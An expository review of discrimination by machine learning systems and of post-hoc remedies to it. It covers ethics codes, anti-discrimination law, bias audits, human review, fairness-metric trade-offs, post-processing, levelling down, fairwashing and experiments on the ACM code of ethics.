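# Can Discrimination by Machine Learning Systems Be Corrected Afterwards? The Evidence on Ethics Codes, Regulation, Audits and Human Review

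## Discrimination by machine learning systems and the remedies applied to it

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Employers, welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and advertisers use such programs to help decide, for example, which applicants to interview, which claims to investigate or which patients should get extra care. Researchers and journalists have found that some of these systems treat women, ethnic minorities, migrants or poor people worse than others. The usual response has been a *post-hoc fix*, a remedy added when a system already exists or is in use, such as a code of ethics, a law, an audit, a human reviewer or an adjustment to the model. Evidence can show whether such fixes reduce the harm or only change how organisations name and measure it, but only once it is clear where the harm comes from and what would count as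 reducing it.

### How a model learns a rule

Suppose a welfare office wants to find claims that contain errors. It has files on several thousand old claims, in each of which a caseworker noted whether the claim was wrong. A *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, feeds these files to a computer, which searches for the combination of facts (household size, say, or gaps in employment) that best separates the faulty claims from the rest. The result is a model, a formula that turns the facts of a new claim into a score. The old files are the *training data*, and the caseworker's note, which the model is built to predict, is the *target variable*. The welfare office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people. It picks a *threshold*, and its staff look into every claim that scores above it.

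Nobody tells the computer which facts should matter, and it cannot check its training examples against the world. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

### Where discrimination enters

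Lists of the ways in which machine learning systems can discriminate vary. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes seven sources of harm between the collection of data and the use of the finished model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) takes five unintentional sources from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) and adds deliberate misuse. Four points are enough for judging remedies: the records, the target variable, the proxies, and the threshold together with the setting in which people use the output.

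Biased records are probably the most familiar problem. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants developed a program to sort them, based on admission files from years when staff had chosen by hand. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so. Records can also mislead when each entry is accurate. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others, they will record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will direct them back there. A group may also be rare in the records, so that the model has few examples of, for instance, heart attacks in women.

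A badly chosen target variable can cause discrimination even when the training data are complete and accurate. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that uses software to select good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, train delays will make them late more often, and the software will rate them lower however well they do the job. A similar problem in criminal justice is hard to fix. Developers cannot observe crime directly, so they train systems on arrests, but Suresh and Guttag point out that the relation between crime and arrests is different in communities that the police watch more closely.

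A *proxy* is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated, as a postcode may stand in for race. A system can therefore still use information about race after race is deleted from its data. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a firm that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation meant that distance could also correlate with race. Other companies kept it. Neither choice is clearly right, because distance did predict turnover, and there is no agreed rule for how strongly an input must correlate with race, or how weakly it must relate to the job, before it must be removed.

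The threshold and the setting are not part of the model itself. A deployer that lowers the threshold flags more people, both correctly and wrongly, and the extra errors may not fall evenly across groups. The people a model is used on may also differ from those in its training data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half the cases used to train the city's welfare model were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas city staff had been flagging around 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Staff may also use a score for a purpose nobody tested it for, as when a court consults a prediction of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

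### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the United States. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one protected group more than another without sufficient justification.

The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains what each side must show in an employment case. If the employer has not openly admitted disparate treatment, a rejected applicant commonly starts by showing that they belong to a protected group, were qualified for the post and were rejected, and that the post then stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must answer with a legitimate reason, and the applicant must then prove that the reason is a pretext. In a disparate impact case, the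 applicant need not prove intent but must show a disproportionate difference in selection rates. The employer may offer a business justification, but the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would have met the employer's aims with less discrimination.

Disparate treatment is an awkward fit for machine learning, because a developer can leave race and sex out of the inputs and have no intent to discriminate. Disparate impact fits better, but Barocas and Selbst saw that it is much harder to use against an accurate model whose inputs happen to be proxies for race or sex, because the employer can produce exactly the statistical link that the rules require. An inaccurate model is open to challenge, since the employer will struggle to show that it predicts performance. Disparate impact is also politically disputed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the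 EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) records that the EEOC withdrew some of its own guidance three weeks later.

### Measuring a disparity

The welfare office in the earlier example has two invented groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A 100 claims contain an error, and in group B 200 do, so the *base rates* of error are 10 and 20 per cent. The model flags 120 people in group A and 240 in group B.

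| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rightly flagged | 48 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 72 | 120 |
| Error missed | 52 | 80 |
| Rightly left alone | 828 | 680 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Selection rate | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |
| Impact ratio | 12 / 24 = 0.5 | 24 / 24 = 1 |
| False positive rate | 72 / 900 = 8% | 120 / 800 = 15% |
| False discovery rate | 72 / 120 = 60% | 120 / 240 = 50% |

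The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system selects, and the *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In hiring, being selected is a benefit, so a group with a low ratio may be at a disadvantage. Here, being selected means being investigated, so the disadvantaged group is group B, which has a ratio of 1.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted property (in this case, claimants who made no error) whom the system flagged. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged wrongly.

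Across the same 2,000 decisions, then, a claimant who made no error is nearly twice as likely to face a needless investigation in group B as in group A, yet a flag is more likely to be a mistake in group A. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in Amsterdam's first model. The false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones (43.88 against 25.86 per cent), but the false discovery rate was lower (33.33 against 39.60 per cent). When base rates differ between groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise the selection rate, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate all at once.

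Filling in the table also requires knowing who truly made an error, but real offices know only who an investigator thought had made one. If the target variable is faulty, all of these measures are faulty too. For example, a test of a model that predicts arrests can count how often it wrongly predicts an arrest, but not how often it wrongly predicts a crime.

### The four remedies

An ethics code is meant to work through the people who build the system. A company, professional body or government writes down principles, and engineers are expected to apply them when they choose the target variable and the inputs. This can reduce discrimination only if the engineers know the code, somebody has the power to delay a product that conflicts with it, and the code is specific enough to favour one choice over another. A general commitment to fairness, for example, does not settle whether to drop commuting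 distance as an input. Barocas and Selbst argue that designers can avoid the unequal effects of a definition of "good" only if they consider them from the outset, so a code introduced once the model is running comes too late for the decision it could most easily have influenced.

Legislators write statutes, which regulators, courts and plaintiffs then enforce. A ban on disparate treatment keeps the protected characteristic itself out of a system's inputs but leaves most proxies in place. A ban on disparate impact applies to the results, whichever of the four points produced the gap. Some statutes instead require a deployer to run an audit or appoint a reviewer, so they do no more good than the audit or reviewer does. All these statutes help only if somebody notices the harm and can prove it, and if enforcement leaves the deployer worse off than complying would. Rejected applicants have difficulty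 noticing discrimination when they cannot see how the system scored anyone else. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that most of these statutes cover only listed characteristics, so they do not apply to a model that disadvantages a newly invented category of people uncorrelated with any protected group.

A *bias audit* tests whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The developer, a paid auditor or an outsider may run it. It takes place at the threshold, where scores become decisions, and it can detect a disparity from any of the four points without identifying which. The auditor must know who belongs to which group and what the right answers were, choose a measure that matches the harm, and test on people like those the system will meet. Suresh and Guttag describe how that last condition failed in face analysis. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common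 test sets, so a system could score well overall while doing badly on those women. An audit changes nothing unless someone acts on a bad result. One test is also unlikely to be enough, and Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, calls for testing and monitoring before, during and after deployment.

*Human review* lets a person, such as a caseworker, recruiter or police officer, accept or override a system's output before it takes effect. This remedy acts only in the setting where the output is used and leaves the records, the target variable and the proxies unchanged. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers a reviewer who checks outputs only as a formality to be a symbolic safeguard. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for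 effective review from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a technical means of intervening, the information to judge the output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Two opposite habits make review less effective. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output despite reasons to doubt it, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard the output even when following it would give better results. Reviewers also see one case at a time, so they cannot see the difference between 8 and 15 per cent in any single file.

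Any of these remedies may prompt a technical adjustment. The developer can collect more examples of a neglected group, reweight the training data so that some past cases count for more than others, redefine the target variable, delete an input, or change what the training process optimises. The deployer can move the threshold. Different problems need different adjustments, as Suresh and Guttag show with two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she retrains it with records of more women who had them. A co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians finds that his model rarely rates women as suitable, but adding more women to his data changes nothing. His target variable is a rating that people gave to earlier candidates, and the ratings in the added records have the same slant, so he needs a different target variable.

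### A scale for judging results

A remedy can succeed in weaker and stronger senses. Four steps separate them:

1. A document exists, such as a code, a statute, an audit report or a written procedure for review.
2. A measured disparity falls.
3. Decisions change, so that the deployer flags, hires or treats different people.
4. Affected people end up better off.

A *nominal fix* stops at the first or second step. It changes the name, the measure or the paperwork, but not the outcomes of the affected people. For example, if critics object to the invented welfare office's false positive rates of 8 and 15 per cent, the office can publish its false discovery rates instead, on which group B does better, without changing any of the 2,000 decisions. A less obvious nominal fix occurs when a developer narrows the gap in a model's recommendations but the staff who receive them go on deciding as before.

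A remedy can also change decisions without helping anyone. Suppose the office wants an impact ratio of 1 for both groups and achieves it by flagging another 120 people in group A at random. About 113 of them will have made no error. Group A's false positive rate rises from 8 to roughly 21 per cent, and nobody in group B benefits. This is *levelling down*, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. It reaches the third step, so it is not a nominal fix, but it fails at the fourth. Evidence at the fourth step is also the most expensive to collect, because someone has to follow people after the decision to find out what happened to them.

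### The process that the system replaced

People made these decisions before the model did, and they will usually make them again if the deployer withdraws it. Whether a model or a correction leaves anyone better off therefore depends on how those people made decisions. Suppose the welfare office's caseworkers used to investigate 10 per cent of the error-free claimants in group A and 20 per cent of those in group B. If the model investigates 8 and 15 per cent, it spares 18 people in group A and 40 in group B, and withdrawing it for fairness would hurt both groups. If the caseworkers had instead investigated 10 per cent of each group, the model would still spare 18 people in group A but would needlessly investigate 40 more in group B. An audit of the model alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the model's figures are the same in both.

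The old process can be biased differently from the new system. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to investigate women wrongly than men, and apparently less likely to investigate non-Dutch applicants wrongly than Dutch ones. The model showed a different pattern. Matching the old process does not make a system fair. A medical journal observed that the British admissions program had introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That may be a fair defence of the program, but the women it turned down had still suffered discrimination.

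Human and algorithmic decisions are often hard to compare because people leave so little record of how they decided. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) stresses how hard it is to find out whether people have discriminated, and argues that algorithms could become a counterweight to human discrimination if the law regulates how developers design them. It warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A caseworker records no score or threshold, and an office normally learns whether a claim was correct only if somebody checked it, so the human false positive rate may be unknown. A deployer that wants to know this rate has to measure it while people are still making the decisions. When Amsterdam ran its model on live applications, the model fully replaced manual selection, so the city could no longer compare the two.

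## What mathematics says a later correction can achieve

The conflict between fairness measures when base rates differ follows from simple arithmetic. It limits what adjusting a finished model can achieve, though less than the proofs first suggest.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known proofs followed a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings could both be true, and that the gap ProPublica found followed from the property Northpointe defended.

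Her result links four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged rightly (one minus the false discovery rate).
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the predicted property whom the system missed.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have the property. The system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the property gives the false positive rate:

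FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 claimants in group C, where 40 per cent of claims contain an error, and 1,000 in group D, where 20 per cent do. Its model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

- Group C: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.31
- Group D: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.12

The model is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of faulty claims, yet it wrongly flags 31 per cent of error-free claimants in group C and 12 per cent in group D. Only the base rates differ, so they account for the whole gap. To close it, the office has to give up equal PPV or equal FNR. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

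Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property. The first of their three conditions is *calibration* within groups, which means, for example, that in each group about 30 per cent of the people who get a score of 30 per cent have the property. The other two conditions require *balance*, which means that people with the property get the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. No scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups.

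Let y be the average score of people with the property and x the average score of people without it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If p differs between the groups, both can satisfy this equation only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. This holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with human experts does not remove the conflict.

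Moving a single threshold up or down does not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and no threshold closed the gap in error rates. Removing inputs also does not help. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and among people with the same outcome also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

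Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the size of the conflict. They show that for a model calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them always equals a "total unfairness budget". This budget is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people who have the property and its share of the people who do not. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and a correction that reduces accuracy increases the total. They found that many fairness methods largely made such exchanges on benchmark data. The sum can understate unfairness, because unfairness in one direction can cancel out unfairness in the other.

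Trading one kind of error for another can be more than a nominal fix, because it changes decisions and some errors are worse than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a false positive in a detention decision means holding someone who would not have offended, whereas in a screening test that only triggers a second look, a missed case may matter more. Somebody has to decide which error matters more, because this cannot be determined mathematically.

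### Adjusting a finished model

*Post-processing* changes how a deployer uses a model's outputs and leaves the model itself alone. The standard method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It can aim at *equalised odds*, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates, or at the weaker target of *equal opportunity*. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. For a lender with a finished credit score, the method works as follows:

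1. The lender collects past cases in which it knows the score, the borrower's group and whether the borrower repaid.
2. For every possible threshold in each group, it calculates what share of repayers and what share of defaulters would get a loan.
3. For equal opportunity, it chooses one threshold per group so that the share of repayers who get loans is the same. Many sets of thresholds do this, and it takes the most profitable.
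4. For equalised odds, the share of defaulters who get loans must match as well, and often no fixed thresholds achieve that. The lender then sets two thresholds within a group, accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and holds a lottery for those in between.
5. When a new applicant arrives, the lender needs only the score and the applicant's group.

This is attractive as a post-hoc fix because nobody has to retrain the model or even see its inputs, but it can leave some people worse off. Suppose the welfare office has only the model's yes-or-no flags and wants equal error rates in groups C and D. It cannot lower the false positive rate in group C without missing more faulty claims there, so it raises the rate in group D. It randomly selects a third of group D, ignores the model's flags for them, and flags 70 per cent of them at random. Group D's false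 negative rate stays at 30 per cent and its false positive rate rises from 12 to 31 per cent, so both error rates now match those in group C. Nobody in group C has gained anything, while about 156 more error-free claimants in group D face an investigation and only 36 per cent of flags in that group are correct.

With full scores a deployer can usually do better than this, but the correction still has a cost. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that used the same threshold for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit. It kept 92.8 per cent under equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent under equalised odds, and 69.8 per cent under equal selection rates. Equalised odds cost so much because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group it predicted worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as a useful incentive, since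 it falls on the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. They also advise deployers to use post-processing only when better data and inputs are no longer an option.

The method also has a legal problem. The lender must know each applicant's group when deciding, and may have to accept one applicant and reject another with the same score because they belong to different groups. That looks like disparate treatment, even if the aim is to reduce disparate impact. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) observe in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that group thresholds may face legal challenges, but that some fairness criteria generally require them. A deployer that does not record race cannot apply race-specific thresholds. Using one threshold for everyone avoids these problems, but in the credit data it left Black people who would have repaid much less likely to qualify than white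 or Asian people who would have.

### Why a correction can come too late

A correction can use only the information in the finished model's output. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which that output contains nothing useful. With one choice of numbers, half of all borrowers repay. The lender knows each borrower's group, which correctly predicts whether they repay in 95 per cent of cases, and their payment record, which does so in 90 per cent. Among borrowers with the same outcome, group and payment record are unrelated.

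A model trained only for accuracy will use the group and ignore the payment record, because the group is a slightly more accurate predictor. Its output then shows only which group the borrower belongs to. Someone who has only that output and wants to equalise the error rates afterwards must give everybody the same answer or decide by a lottery with the same odds for everybody, and either method is wrong half the time. A developer who had required equal error rates during training would have used the payment record and been wrong 10 per cent of the time.

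This example is deliberately extreme, and how often real models resemble it is an empirical question. Hardt and colleagues had proved that post-processing loses nothing if it starts from the best possible estimate of each person's probability, since that score would still contain the information in the payment record. Woodworth and colleagues answer that, in general, nobody can learn that ideal score from a limited amount of data, and that the same failure can occur when a developer restricts the model to a few inputs. Training for fairness is also difficult, because finding the best fair yes-or-no model is computationally intractable in general. Woodworth and colleagues recommend imposing approximate fairness during training and then using fresh data to correct the remaining unfairness afterwards.

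### Levelling down

The lottery in group D was a case of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a normal consequence of how developers choose fair models. Rates can be equal at any level, so developers usually take the most accurate model that equalises them. Changing the least certain predictions sacrifices the least accuracy. Both groups contain such predictions, so this method improves some results for the worse-off group and worsens some for the better-off one.

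They illustrate this with a program that predicts lung cancer. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black patients will develop the disease, and that the program identifies 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Lowering the threshold for Black patients raises their number to 70 but leads to more needless scans. The developer decides that lowering it further would reduce accuracy too much, and instead raises the threshold for white patients until the program identifies only 70 of them. This last step closes the gap, but it leaves ten more white patients with an undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

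Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets. With both toolkits, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. They also cite computer vision tests by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they tend to report only the gap, not each group's rate.

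A loss to the better-off group is not levelling down if it lets someone else gain. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans, a scan that one patient loses can go to another who needs it more. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that benefit no one else. They would replace equality with a minimum. In the example, the program might have to find at least 75 per cent of cancers in each group. The developer would then have to find more of the cancers in Black patients, accepting more false alarms, and would have no reason to find fewer in white patients.

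### Effects after the decision

Even a correction that gives a disadvantaged group more favourable decisions can leave its members worse off later. Liu and colleagues studied this in a mathematical model of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A borrower gains on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank lends only to people with a chance of at least 85 per cent, because a default costs it the amount it lent, while a repaid loan earns it only the interest. In a small group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 50 per cent chance, and the rest have less. The bank lends to the 20, and the group's average score rises by 7 points.

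Now a rule requires equal selection rates. The bank lends to half the applicants in a much larger group, so it raises the small group's rate to half as well. The 30 additional borrowers lose 25 points each on average, so the small group's average score falls by half a point, whereas without the rule it would have risen by 7 points. If those 30 had an 80 per cent chance of repaying, they would gain 20 points each on average, and the group's average would rise by 13 points under the rule.

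Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. If banks are stricter than borrowers' own interests require, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers the average. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. However, corrections are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how well the group repays. The model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, which favours the profit-maximising bank because people can lose a good deal when a bank wrongly turns them down.

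### Passing an audit without changing a decision

A deployer that wants to look fair can publish the measure on which it scores best, but it can also present a different model, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019). They use the word to mean promoting the false belief that a model respects ethical values. Their method uses a *surrogate*, a short list of rules that imitates a complicated model and supposedly explains it. Their program, LaundryML, searches many such lists for ones that match the real model's decisions for most people but have a smaller gap between groups. A dishonest company could show an auditor the best of these lists and keep using the real model.

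The researchers tested LaundryML on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The real model's selection rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The chosen surrogate agreed with 91 per cent of the real model's decisions but had a gap of only 6 points. According to a separate auditing tool, sex was the second most influential input in the real model and the least influential in the surrogate. On the COMPAS data, the real model had a gap of 17 points and the surrogate 8, although they agreed on only 75 per cent of decisions. Individual complaints were even easier to deal with. For every rejected woman the researchers tested in the census data, LaundryML found a list of rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

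This would be a fix in name only, because the surrogate doesn't make the decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated the trick in a laboratory, not at a company. Whether it works depends on what evidence the auditor accepts. An auditor who has the real decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the 13-point gap directly, without the surrogate.

However, a company may choose which decisions to hand over. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier work in which a decision maker fools the auditor by publishing a biased sample of labelled cases as proof of fairness. The paper proposes using what the auditor already knows before the company answers any questions. This could make some manipulation harder, but the paper calls designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation an open problem. *Fair Enough?* (2023) extends the idea of fairwashing to fairness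 methods. A company can cherry-pick these methods to give a false impression that its system respects ethical values, even if every figure in the audit is accurate.

### Approximate equality and its cost

Few deployers need rates that are exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate to each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximately satisfying their own fairness conditions requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the allowed difference shrinks towards zero, while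 Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed 5 points.

Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets. For mathematics exams in Ukraine, where the base rates of urban and rural pupils differed by 12 points, they found solutions whether the model selected 5 per cent of pupils or 90 per cent. They found none for German exams, where the difference was 18 points. They also found none for boys and girls in the Ukrainian-language exam, where the difference was only 6 points but both base rates were low. Solutions are scarcer when base rates are far from 50 per cent.

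These results are encouraging but easy to overstate. The search used the true outcomes to check whether a suitable set of people existed. It did not train a model that could find those people in advance. Whether the rates count as "approximately equal" also depends on whether the tolerance applies to their difference or their ratio. If the welfare office's model improved from a PPV of 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups, with the same FNR, its false positive rates would fall to about 5 per cent in group C and 2 per cent in group D. The gap would be within 5 points, and far fewer people would face a needless investigation. Yet an error-free claimant in group C would still be 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group D, the same ratio as before.

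Corrections do not always cost much accuracy either. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases in which an organisation could help only a fixed number of people or projects:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San José, California
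- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 crowdfunding appeals by teachers, which the researchers posed themselves using public data

After training, the researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group, and they tested the result on later data. In Johnson County, the share of people in need whom the uncorrected models reached was 40 to 100 per cent higher among white people than among Black people. After the correction, the shares were about equal. In all four cases, the precision of the list changed by no more than one percentage point.

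This is probably the best evidence that a simple later correction can work. It does not conflict with the theorems, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only one measure. A fixed number of places also helps, because the people who join or leave the list are all near the threshold, so exchanging them probably makes the list little worse. In the credit data, where the number of loans was not fixed, enforcing equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7 per cent. The four cases all involved offering help, so they are weak evidence about policing or detention. The tests also ended once the list of names was drawn up, so they could not establish whether staff would follow it or whether the help would do any good.

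### What the theorems take as given

All of these calculations depend on recorded outcomes, so if the record is biased, a correction can satisfy a fairness measure and still leave a real disparity in place. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an example from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. In such studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a characteristic such as the applicant's apparent race.

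Even with accurate records, an audit can fail to distinguish between lenders that most people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues describe two such lenders. One adds the applicant's race, or a close proxy for it, to a score based on financial behaviour. The other uses only income, which directly affects repayment but differs between races. Hardt and colleagues constructed the two cases so that scores, groups and repayments had identical statistics, so no audit that uses only those three things can distinguish the lenders. They therefore recommend their own measure for finding problems that need investigation, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

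The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, but an institution's own rules may change them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold if people adjust their behaviour to the rule that classifies them. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect but useful model can achieve this only if the groups' base rates end up equal. The proof that such a rule exists does not establish that real claimants or defendants would respond in that way.

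Finally, the harm depends on how an institution uses a score. Chouldechova points out that some courts use risk scores to set penalties, while some probation services use them to decide who gets support. Even if the model, its error rates and any correction to them were identical in both places, a group with a high false positive rate would get undeserved punishment in the courts and extra help from the probation service.

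## Experiments on ethics codes and written instructions

People have to decide which errors matter most and what a score may be used for, because mathematics cannot determine either. A code of ethics is meant to help them decide well. Researchers have occasionally tested whether codes do this, and have more recently run similar tests on written instructions to AI models.

### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions in software development. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant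 imagined joining a company as lead developer and read 11 *vignettes*, short descriptions of a dilemma, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each vignette, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. In one, the two actions were downloading data to a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office.

About half of the participants (29 students and 49 professionals, chosen at random) learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The others (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions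 tests and polluted less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

Those shares are 43 and 38 per cent. With groups this small, the figures are compatible with an effect anywhere from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 24. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit on this question unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The title of NC State's announcement, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the result supports.

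The design limits the result in other ways. Both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general statement rather than with no statement at all. Participants reported what they would do after a single reading, without pressure from a deadline or a manager. A code that colleagues cite for years might work differently. None of the six topics taken from the programmers' forum concerned discrimination. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

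In a more encouraging side result, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students had. This may mean that a vivid example works better than a list of principles. However, knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may differ from the others in other ways.

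### Testing what engineers build

Experiments of this kind remain rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what engineers build instead of what they say they would do. About 400 AI engineers each developed a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of ethical problems and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the true performance of 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who received it worked harder and responded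 more to incentives. If this holds elsewhere, an ethics code will do the most good when it leads a company to pay for better data, since an individual engineer usually cannot make that decision.

### Ethics staff inside companies

Many technology companies employ people to put their ethics principles into practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with these workers and on observation of industry workshops and training. Colleagues mostly welcomed the workers' goals, but the companies rewarded staff for frequently launching new products that made money. The ethics workers found it hard to prove or quantify what their work had achieved, since keeping a discriminatory product off the market produces no revenue figures. Those who pressed on took personal risks, which weighed most on workers from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to help.

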